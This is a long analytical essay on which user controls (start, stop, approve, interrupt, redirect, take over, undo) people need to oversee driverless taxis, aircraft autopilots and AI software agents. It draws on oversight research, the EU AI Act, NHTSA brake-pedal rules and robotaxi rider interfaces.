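# The minimum user controls needed to oversee highly autonomous systems

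## Oversight, autonomy and the kinds of user control

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that a person watches a machine do a task and can change what it does when something goes wrong. The machine may be a car, an aircraft or a computer program, and "autonomous" means only that it runs for some time without a person's input. As that time grows longer, designers tend to remove controls, which are the inputs, such as buttons, menu items and typed instructions, that let the person change the system's behaviour. Some robotaxis let the passenger do little more than start and end the ride. How many controls designers can remove before the person no longer oversees the system depends at least as much on the person as on the machine.

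Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much harm it averts. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Three systems and their overseers

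In a driverless car, software interprets the readings of cameras and other sensors, plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes. The company that runs the car may rely on the rider and a remote operator, who monitors the car over a data link, to notice trouble. The rider has no training for this, may not know how to drive, and may be asleep.

An airliner's autopilot does a narrower job than a highly autonomous system. It holds a heading or an altitude, or follows a route the pilots entered, while the pilots make decisions such as how to avoid a storm. They have trained for years, they rehearse failures in simulators, and they have controls in front of them for flying the aircraft themselves.

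A software agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, using a browser or sending messages. Its overseer is usually its user, who often wrote the task and knows its purpose better than anyone, but seldom has any training in how agents fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user is pursuing a goal of their own while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and trying to foresee the consequences.

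Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight does not arise incidentally and that somebody has to assign the role and train people for it. Only the pilot clearly meets this standard, since nobody does this for a taxi passenger. Still, the passenger may be the only person who can smell smoke, and an agent's user may be the only one who can tell that the agent has misread the request. It therefore makes sense to call people overseers if the design relies on them to notice and correct a fault. Engineers who study a system's records and retrain it also oversee it in a sense, but their corrections usually come too late for the trip or task in progress.

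### From noticing to taking effect

To prevent harm by intervening, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, act in time, and have the action take effect. A button only provides a way to act, so oversight can fail at any of these four steps even when the button works.

A person supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles may have a working stop button for each one and still fail to notice when to press it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that such a job may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

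Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. For example, the plan might be to remove old backups, while the command names the wrong folder.

A system's design may not leave the person overseeing it enough time to act. Sterz and colleagues describe an override that is available for only a split second, so the person may fail to press it even after deciding to.

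An agent may also stop immediately when told to, but too late, for example after it has sent a payment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work against agents whose actions are irreversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that a person "in the loop" is not a meaningful control if that person arrives after the consequential change.

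The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether the system recovers.

### Eight controls

Most of what an overseer can do to a running system falls under eight headings.

| Control | What the overseer does | Example |
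|---|---|---|
| Start | Sets the system going on a task or trip | A rider confirms departure |
| Stop | Tells the system to cease its current activity, at once, after it reaches a safe state, or after it finishes a step | A rider asks the car to pull over |
| Approve | Gives or refuses consent while the system waits | A user confirms a payment before the agent makes it |
| Interrupt | Halts the system during its work, usually to correct it and let it go on | A user pauses an agent that has opened the wrong file |
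| Redirect | Changes the goal, route or constraints without doing the task | A rider enters a new destination |
| Select a mode | Puts the system into a state in which the same input, or none, produces different behaviour | A pilot switches the autopilot from holding altitude to descending |
| Take over | Does the task directly, in the system's place | A pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand |
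| Undo | Reverses something the system has already done | A user restores a deleted file |

Stopping and interrupting may share a button, but an interruption keeps the work done so far, so the person can correct the agent without starting again. With mode selection, the overseer can lose track of which mode is active. Whether an action can be undone depends as much on its effects as on the interface. Software can often keep a copy of a deleted file, but a collision cannot be reversed, so cars and aircraft have to prevent many failures that the user of a software agent could repair.

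Surveys of software agents classify user controls a little differently. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five recurring mechanisms: a preview of the plan, confirmation of single steps, a way to interrupt, pause or take over, an explanation of each action, and a preference for reversible actions. A preview works as approval only if the agent waits for an answer. An explanation is not a control, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but the overseer may need one to judge what the agent is doing. Grouping interruption with takeover is harmless for most office software but misleading for a driverless taxi, because a rider who cannot drive can stop the car but cannot take it over.

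### What makes oversight meaningful

Sterz and colleagues, a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists, hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button or manual control, while someone checking an AI tool that ranks university applicants may need only the freedom to disregard its output. A malfunctioning stop button gives no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Self-control means that the person can decide on any of the available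 courses of action and follow through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent. Fitting intentions are those appropriate to the role, above all the intention to reduce risk with due regard for everyone affected.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The account also implies that a passenger who cannot affect what the car does bears no responsibility for it, however closely they were watching.

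The four conditions fit the four steps fairly well. Noticing and judging take knowledge and sustained attention, and an act takes effect only if the person has causal power. Intentions don't correspond to any one step, but they matter a good deal for software agents. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness in the AI tool that ranks them, two duties that conflict. An agent's user who wants the job done by the evening has a similar reason to approve a doubtful step.

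Sterz and colleagues' theory leaves open how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting." They defend this vagueness on the ground that the amount needed varies by setting. That seems right, but a designer cannot use the theory alone to decide which controls to keep.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, approaches the matter through a list of abilities. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

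- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

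Sterz and colleagues, who examined a nearly identical draft, found the list loosely assembled because it mixes very concrete items, such as a stop button, with very open-ended ones, such as an understanding of the system's limits. The list also omits any understanding of what goes into the system and barely covers the overseer's intentions. It is more specific about timing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the article to software agents and concludes that a consent screen at the start of a job is not enough, because the person must be able to step in while the work is under way.

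These duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products of Annex I. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the duties to these dates and cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons.

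Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or airliners. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) places motor vehicles and civil aviation in Section B of Annex I. Only a few other articles apply to high-risk AI in those products, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, EU aviation rule-makers must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when they regulate AI safety components. A software agent comes under Article 14 only if its use counts as high-risk. Screening job applicants would count, but booking a holiday normally would not. For the three systems compared here, Article 14 is more useful as a description of what an overseer needs than as a rule.

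### Five roles for the user of an agent

A designer decides how much control an overseer gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the options as five roles that a user can play. The paper illustrates all five with one agent, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. Each time, the user asks the agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

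As an operator, the user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help, such as search terms or a summary. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, can edit its plan, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work and asks the user for advice; the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

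Along this scale, users lose controls in a rough order, starting with takeover, then most redirection, then approval, until only stop remains. Actual products do not always keep even that. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the five roles to rate thirty agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously had none documented. With two of the five browser agents, users could not easily step in between sending a request and receiving the result. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some controls may exist without being documented.

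Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised.

This is convincing as a claim about what developers can choose, but it does not show that the choices have equal drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the point of deploying an agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Their proposed measure of autonomy also reintroduces capability. Evaluators would first run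 the agent alone, then add user involvement round by round until it reached a set success rate, and the amount of involvement it needed would determine its level. A weak agent built to run unattended would fail alone and get a lower level than its design implies.

Physical systems further limit which user controls are practical, since a car at speed may need to swerve before anyone could approve it. However well the car drives, someone must still decide whether to fit a steering wheel that a passenger can use.

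### The removal test

One can find the smallest set of controls by removing them one at a time. A control belongs in the set if removing it leaves some serious failure that cannot be corrected by the remaining controls, automatic safeguards, or other people, such as a remote operator.

If a rider in a driverless taxi can stop the car but not change its destination, a wrong address wastes time and perhaps means paying a second fare, but the rider can still get out and book another car. If the rider can't stop the car either, a rider who smells smoke depends entirely on the car's sensors or on someone at a distance to stop it.

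The minimal set of controls can depend on which control the designer removes first. If an agent's user can both refuse a deletion beforehand and undo it afterwards, either control seems dispensable while the other remains, but removing both would leave the user unable to prevent or reverse a damaging deletion. The same system may therefore have more than one minimal set, and a control that is unnecessary now may become necessary after a redesign.

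A control corrects a failure only if the person who has it can notice the problem, judge it and act in time, and if the action takes effect. For example, a trained pilot who disconnects the autopilot can fly the aircraft, but a rider who cannot drive and uses the same kind of switch in a driverless car would be left in a moving vehicle with no driver.

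## Start and stop as the only controls

In 2014 Google announced a small driverless car with almost no controls except start and stop. Google's *Just press go* describes a cabin with two seats and seat belts, room for belongings, buttons to start and stop, and a screen showing the route. Google left out the steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal because its software and sensors would do all the driving. It planned to build about a hundred prototypes.

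Even this car needed more than start and stop inputs, because somebody had to supply a destination beforehand. Google also planned to have its safety drivers test early versions that had manual controls.

The company capped the prototypes' speed at 25 mph. This made the stop button more useful than it would be in a faster car, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking hard, at half the acceleration of gravity, needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 115 metres from 75 mph, the top speed of Zoox's robotaxi (Carrier Management, 2026).

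### Controls in four robotaxis

Later robotaxis give riders more controls. The table compares Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, the Zoox, the cars of Waymo (which grew out of Google's project), and a Hyundai-based robotaxi that Motional designed for customers of the ride-hailing company Lyft.

The Cybercab entries come from Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026). The Motional entries come from the company's *Designing a Familiar and Intuitive Driverless Robotaxi Experience* (2021) and *DriverlessEd Chapter 6*. The Waymo entries come from Waymo's description of its rider support, Link's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* (2020) and Smiley's *Going in circles*. The Zoox entries come from NHTSA (2025), a permit for free demonstration rides issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. A dash means that these documents do not describe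 the control; the car may still have it.

| Rider's action | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox | Waymo | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the ride | Touchscreen | — | "Start Ride" button | Physical button, touchscreen or phone app |
| Change the destination | Phone app | — | — | Touchscreen |
| Ask the car to pull over | Touchscreen, phone app or overhead Stop button | Through a remote assistant | Button in the car or in the phone app | Physical button or touchscreen |
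| Call support | Touchscreen, telephone or overhead Stop button | Audio link at any time | Button in the car, or call or chat through the phone app | Physical button, plus two ceiling buttons for priority calls |
| Open a door | Touchscreen, phone app or door lever | — | Phone unlocks it at pick-up | Phone app unlocks it at pick-up |

None of the four has only start and stop controls. A Cybercab rider can change the destination during the trip and has several ways to end it early. The Pull Over icon is for ordinary use. The overhead Stop button also signals the car to pull over and connects the rider to support. Pulling the door lever all the way up releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, although at high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla reserves the Stop button and the lever for emergencies and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident.

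Where a control is placed determines who can use it. In the Cybercab, the destination can be changed only in the phone app, so a rider whose phone is dead, or who is using someone else's booking, may be unable to change it. Motional says its riders can change the destination on the screens in the car, so anyone sitting there can do it. Motional's *Wait for Me* explains that the start, help and pull-over buttons below those screens have different shapes to help riders with impaired vision.

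All four companies also let riders contact a person. This matters more than any single button, because a rider can describe a problem that no designer anticipated. It works only if someone answers, understands the problem and can act on it. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, fits its test vehicles with a support button and, beside it, a red SOS/Stop button. It warns that riders who repeatedly use the support button without need may lose their place in the test.

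### One button in an aircraft

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, comes closer to a single control than any of these cars. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) explains that a pilot or passenger can start it by pushing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure. The system then picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

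One button is enough for a passenger whose pilot has collapsed, because the passenger just wants to land and any suitable runway will do. Taxi riders need more controls, since they want to go to different places and may change their minds on the way.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 (McMillin, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*). A Beechcraft King Air with only its two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system engaged automatically, without anyone pressing the button. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* confirms that they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, with a pressure failure they could not explain.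 The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told AIN that the emergency systems were "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could leave the flying to Autoland or take it all back. The automated radio message falsely announced "pilot incapacitation". Another pilot nearby heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller still told other traffic that the King Air had no radio.

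The false announcement seems to have done no harm, since controllers would have cleared the runway for an emergency landing anyway. Such an error could matter more if controllers had to choose between two aircraft in trouble. An untrained passenger would also be unable to take over and fly by hand, as the pilots could.

### An agent with run and stop

A software agent can have equally few controls. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, for example, has only a log and an off-switch. A user might ask such an agent to sort a shared folder of contracts and email each client a summary. The request may be several paragraphs long, which gives the user far more say at the start than a taxi rider who enters an address, but after that the user can only let the agent continue or stop it.

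Halfway through the job, the user sees that the agent is about to send one client another client's prices. Pressing stop prevents that email but leaves the folder half sorted, and the user has to work out which clients the agent has already informed. Stopping a taxi usually leaves the rider somewhere tolerable, at a kerb, but stopping a software job halfway can be worse than never starting it.

The user can write a better request and press run again, but whether that works depends on how well the agent takes account of what it has already done. If it starts from the beginning, some clients will get two emails.

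### What a rider cannot tell the car

Pressing one of two buttons conveys one bit of information. Choosing one address out of a million takes about twenty bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. The timing of the press adds some information, since a rider who presses stop outside a hospital presumably wants to get out there. But the press doesn't convey the rider's reason, and the right response often depends on it. If there is a fire in the cabin, the car needs to stop at once, but if the rider feels a little sick, it can wait until it reaches a side street.

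*I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a Safe Autonomy blog post by the engineer Philip Koopman, lists situations in which a passenger may need to overrule a car. In one, somebody tries to break into the car while it waits at a traffic light. In another, a wildfire has reached a town, and the car is programmed not to drive through heavy smoke even though escape may require it. Koopman also asks what an eight-year-old riding alone should be able to command the car to do.

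In a case reported in January 2025, a Waymo kept circling a parking lot with its passenger, Mike Johns, inside. According to Smiley, who cites a report by the Los Angeles television station KCAL, the stop button seemingly did not work, and Johns had to contact Waymo's support staff to get the car stopped.

Johns already had the right control. If the button did fail, it was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and more buttons connected to the same faulty part would not have helped. Smiley suggests that a poor internet connection might explain a failure in the phone app but asks why the button inside the car failed too. She wants riders to have a reliable stop button, an emergency help button, and a way to stop and get out without an internet connection. The Cybercab's door lever partly meets the last demand because its mechanical release opens the door even without power, but riders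 still depend on the car to stop when it is moving.

Being unable to change the destination is usually only a nuisance, but it may be dangerous in a wildfire. If the car is heading towards the fire, a rider with only a stop button can get out and walk, but cannot send the car back the way it came. A new destination would also have been worth trying in Johns's car, though it would have failed if the problem was that the car couldn't find its way out of the lot. Changing the destination doesn't help a rider under attack at a red light, because the car has to wait there wherever it is going.

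Koopman also describes a much more ordinary request, in which a passenger says "I want to get out now" while the car is stopped at a light. Changing the destination to the current street might work, but if a parent entered the original destination, it is unclear whether a child should be able to replace it.

Koopman thinks a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop if a car tries to drive into flood water. Stopping keeps the car out of the water, but it doesn't get the passenger home, because the same software may choose the same flooded road when the trip resumes. The passenger needs a way to rule out that road and keep the rest of the trip. The user of the email agent needs the same control, and would probably need it far more often, since a long software task contains many actions that the user might object to.

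**Go more slowly.** None of the table's sources mentions a speed control for riders. A car might get through thin smoke safely at walking pace, and a rider with a back injury might want a gentler trip on any day. Stopping and restarting the car is a poor substitute for slowing it down. But companies and regulators can address much of this in advance by capping speed, as Google did. NHTSA limited the Zoox demonstration cars to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. A slower car would not have helped Johns, and it would make matters worse for someone fleeing an attacker. Riders can probably do without this message more safely than any of the other four.

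**Moving when the software keeps the car waiting.** The most serious gap is that a passenger cannot make a waiting car move. Neither start nor stop helps when an attacker is at the window, because the trip has already begun and the car is already standing still. Opening the door would make things worse. A human driver could pull away, even at the risk of injuring the attacker, and would be responsible for that decision. Koopman adds that a passenger who suspects a police officer is an impostor may want to keep moving until an emergency dispatcher confirms that the stop is genuine.

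The wildfire case has the same structure, but Zoox's record shows that smoke can also cause the opposite failure, in which a car keeps driving when it should stop. The 2025 permit barred Zoox's cars from driving in heavy smoke, though it let them depart temporarily from its conditions when safety required it in an emergency. Carrier Management reports that Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke. A stop button helps a rider whose car drives into smoke that its sensors have missed, but not a rider whose car stays put while the fire approaches.

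Other robotaxi failures also include both moving when the car should stop and stopping when it should move. Carrier Management lists cars that drove into construction zones or around stopped school buses, and cars that froze on flooded roads or at busy intersections. An interface with only start and stop gives the rider some protection against the first kind of failure but none against the second.

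A "go" button is risky because the car may be waiting for a pedestrian whom the passenger has not seen, and the passenger may be drunk, impatient or a child. People can misuse a stop button too, for example to block traffic, but a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that moves when it should not. A more limited control might let the passenger ask to leave, with the car moving only if its sensors show a clear path. This would help a passenger escape an attacker when there is room to turn around, but not when the attacker is standing in front of the car.

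Companies can instead leave such decisions to remote staff. Koopman objects that remote staff are expensive, that the arrangement scales badly, and that waiting for an answer may take too long in an emergency. In a natural disaster, many passengers would need help at once, just when the emergency services were busiest. The objection about delay is strongest when someone is attacking the car, because an attacker needs only seconds to break a window. A rider with half an hour's warning of a fire could more reasonably rely on a call.

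An explain control would tell the rider why the car is behaving as it is. Johns could see that his car was going in circles, but he had much less to go on in judging whether it would correct itself on the next lap. Motional found in its user research that passengers feel more comfortable when they understand why a driverless car makes certain decisions, and it designed its screens partly to help them understand. An explanation can also change what a rider does. If a car halts in a burning town because of smoke, waiting for it to move may be fatal, whereas a halt for a passing fire engine will soon end. The rider under attack already knows what is wrong and gains little from an explanation.

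Children raise a different problem because they may be able to reach any control added for adults. Koopman would probably not let an eight-year-old leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid school, but he thinks a 14-year-old might be trusted to get a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke. So far companies and regulators have dealt with this mainly by limiting who may ride. Tesla does not allow children under 13 in the Cybercab. The 2025 Zoox permit excluded children under eight and required passengers under 18 to travel with someone over 18.

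Age limits aren't enough, since an adult passenger may be drunk or ill. Requiring a sober, licensed driver in every car would solve this, but it would exclude many of the people driverless cars could help most.

### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

US rules still require a brake pedal, even in a car that no human will ever drive. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, which dates from 1995, was written on the assumption that every car has a driver. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual driving controls. These vehicles would need on-board systems that apply the brakes, and a design that could brake only on signals from outside the vehicle would not qualify. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, stopping-distance limits would remain, and automated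 cars that keep manual controls would still need a pedal.

One argument for the change is that the pedal serves no purpose in such a car. Another, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, is that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving system.

This is a good argument against a pedal, which brakes the car wherever it is, but a much weaker one against a button that requests a stop, because the software can still choose a safe place. However, the pedal can work when the driving software does not respond. Whether to keep it therefore depends on whether passengers braking at the wrong moment are a greater danger than software failing to respond to a stop request. Neither Crowell's summary nor *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous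 Vehicles* (2026), by another law firm, Sidley, gives figures for either danger.

The proposal also leaves the stop button undefined. In a footnote quoted by Sidley, NHTSA writes that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct an automated car to stop, or how the car should respond. For now, the agency will rely on its authority to investigate safety defects and seek recalls. It intends to address the question later in performance standards for automated driving. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash Innovation by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* criticises the agency for removing barriers without using the opportunity to address inevitable problems in advance.

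The omission looks odd given that the proposal would require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat. NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. A passenger who sees the light before departure can get out, but if it comes on while the car is moving, the standard would not guarantee the passenger any way to ask the car to pull over.

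The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run driver licensing, vehicle registration and traffic enforcement in the United States and Canada, objected in a letter of 26 August. AAMVA (2026) asks NHTSA to keep manual brake controls that passengers, police and fire crews can use in emergencies. It also warns that cars could have an on-board braking system and a separate passenger stop control, with no common rules for how the two work together. It wants NHTSA to write those rules before removing the pedal requirement.

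The request for common rules is the more persuasive one. Riders use cars from different companies, and someone in a smoke-filled cabin should not have to find out whether the button stops the car or only places a call. Keeping a manual brake is harder to justify for passengers alone, because without a steering wheel it can only stop the car in its lane, which may put them in more danger on a fast road.

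### The terms of Zoox's exemption

Until the rule changes, a company needs an exemption to carry paying passengers in a car without a brake pedal. Waymo has not needed one because its cars have steering wheels and pedals, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox applied for one in August 2025. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, the company says it omitted the pedal because it designed the vehicle never to have a human driver.

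NHTSA granted the application in July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards, including the brake standard, and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). It allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it needs state and local approval before charging fares.

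Most of the exemption terms reported by Carrier Management concern oversight by the company and the regulator. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where its cars operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can adjust the conditions based on how the cars behave, and can withdraw the exemption if major safety problems appear. It will also issue Operational Authorizations, which may expand as the technology matures.

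The permit for the earlier demonstration rides similarly required a trained remote assistant to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over. It also required seat belts, a horn and warning labels. Parts of the published letter are blacked out, but none of the legible conditions requires a stop control for the passenger.

NHTSA found the Zoox vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety disputes the basis for this finding, saying there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains more broadly that most robotaxi companies do not disclose how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody outside those companies can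 calculate a crash rate (Funk and O'Neil, 2026).

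## What happens after a stop command

NHTSA has left open how a driverless car should respond when a passenger tells it to stop. The car could brake hard where it is or drive on until it finds a lay-by, and either would count as obeying. Factory machine designers have separate names for commands like these.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what each does to a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm brakes, so that it stays on its path, and cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop brakes the arm in the same controlled way but leaves the power on afterwards.

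Cutting the power to a machine can be dangerous. For example, an electromagnet holding a heavy steel part will drop it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an edition of the international standard for emergency stops, notes that magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep working during a stop. According to Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, the stop categories a machine needs depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

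Leaving the power on is also dangerous, because the machine can start again. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor while a robot system was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot hit the worker. Under the ISO standard, no start command may take effect after an emergency stop until someone resets the stop by hand.

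ISO also requires that an operator can press the stop button without considering the effects. The designer must choose in advance a way of stopping that creates no new hazards. This is much harder for a car than for a machine bolted to a factory floor, because the safest place to stop a car depends on the traffic at that moment.

### Three ways to end a Cybercab ride

The Cybercab's response to a stop command depends on the control used and on the road. The table lists the responses Tesla describes.

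| Method | City street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-over request on the touchscreen or phone | Stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can | Does the same, but may take longer |
| Stop button | Makes the same roadside stop and connects the rider to support | Does the same, but may take longer |
| Door lever, pulled all the way up | Stops in its lane as soon as it safely can | May pull over instead |

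A rider who presses the Stop button expecting the car to brake hard on the spot will be surprised.

The car's responses are closest to category 2 stops, because the car needs power after it stops, for example so support staff can speak to the rider through the cabin speakers. None is a category 0 stop, and none should be, because a car that lost all power on a highway would keep rolling with nothing steering it.

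On a quiet city street, it may matter little whether the car stops at the kerb or in its lane. On a highway, a car stopped in a traffic lane is in serious danger, but reaching the roadside takes time, which matters if there is a fire in the cabin. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so if it needs 20 seconds to find a place to stop, it travels nearly 600 metres. Tesla doesn't say above what speed pulling the lever makes the car pull over instead of stopping in its lane, so the rider can't be sure which to expect.

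Tesla's instructions are also hard to reconcile. Tesla recommends the pull-over request when there is no immediate danger, but after describing all three methods, it warns riders not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger, because ending a trip improperly can cause an accident. The warning presumably concerns the door lever, but a rider who takes it literally may hesitate to press anything. ISO's rule for factory machines is meant to prevent this kind of hesitation.

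Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. If a car's cameras fail in a tunnel, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, but the same stop would be a poor choice for a fully working car next to an empty car park. The comparison is harder when passengers face an emergency such as a fire inside the car, because the car can detect surrounding traffic but may not detect the fire.

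### Recommendations for passenger stops

*Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, 2019) describes how a driverless taxi should respond when a passenger requests an emergency stop. Its examples of emergencies include a cabin fire, a threat of violence from another passenger, and a bridge collapse. The car should first look for an immediately available place to stop, out of traffic if possible. If there is none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane. It could then switch on its hazard lights and warn the passengers that other vehicles may pass close by.

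The car could also stay put until someone, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to continue. This resembles the manual reset on a factory machine, except that the person resetting it may be miles away and unable to see why the passenger pressed the button.

The consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop. Cancelling would help someone who pressed the button by mistake and is now slowing down in fast traffic. However, if one passenger stops the car because another is threatening them, the attacker could cancel the stop. Sending cancellations through a remote operator would reduce this danger but delay the correction of a mistake.

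To discourage misuse, the consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement of the button, and a control that takes two motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. But ISO defines an emergency stop as one that a single human action can start. Requiring two motions makes an accidental stop less likely, but it also slows down a frightened passenger and may prevent someone with limited use of their hands from operating the control. The consortium recognises the accessibility problem and says more research may be needed on which deterrents work.

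It also recommends immediate feedback, either by slowing the car or by announcing that it is about to stop. Slowing seems better on a city street, since a deaf or panicking passenger will still feel it. On a highway the car may have to keep its speed until it reaches the hard shoulder, so an announcement and a message on the screen are more practical there.

A 2020 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommends that every driverless fleet vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call function, or both. This is weaker than the 2019 document, which recommended an emergency stop that is always available to passengers, because a car with only a call button would qualify. AVSC explains that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against the danger of unexpected results in traffic.

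AVSC argues for giving passengers some control mainly because it will build public trust. That is a reason to install a button, but trust in a button that works badly would be harmful. AVSC also covers practical matters, including how staff diagnose the situation and what happens after the stop. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says the emergency functions should be noticeably different from ordinary ones such as a route change.

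### Lifts and trains

ANSI reports that AVSC's director, Edward Straub, compared these functions to the stop and call buttons in a lift. Passengers understand that they don't control the lift but can stop it and ask for help.

The comparison with lifts is a better argument for a call button than for a stop button. In many modern passenger lifts, the stop switch is behind a lock or needs a key, so ordinary passengers have only an alarm or a telephone. Stopping a lift between floors traps everyone inside, and an attacker could trap them that way. Someone who feels ill is usually better off continuing to the next floor.

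Similarly, pulling the alarm on many trains alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next station instead of stopping in a tunnel, where it would be harder for passengers to get out and for fire crews to reach them. Railways also fine people who misuse the alarm. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests that research may show a need for similar policies in driverless cars.

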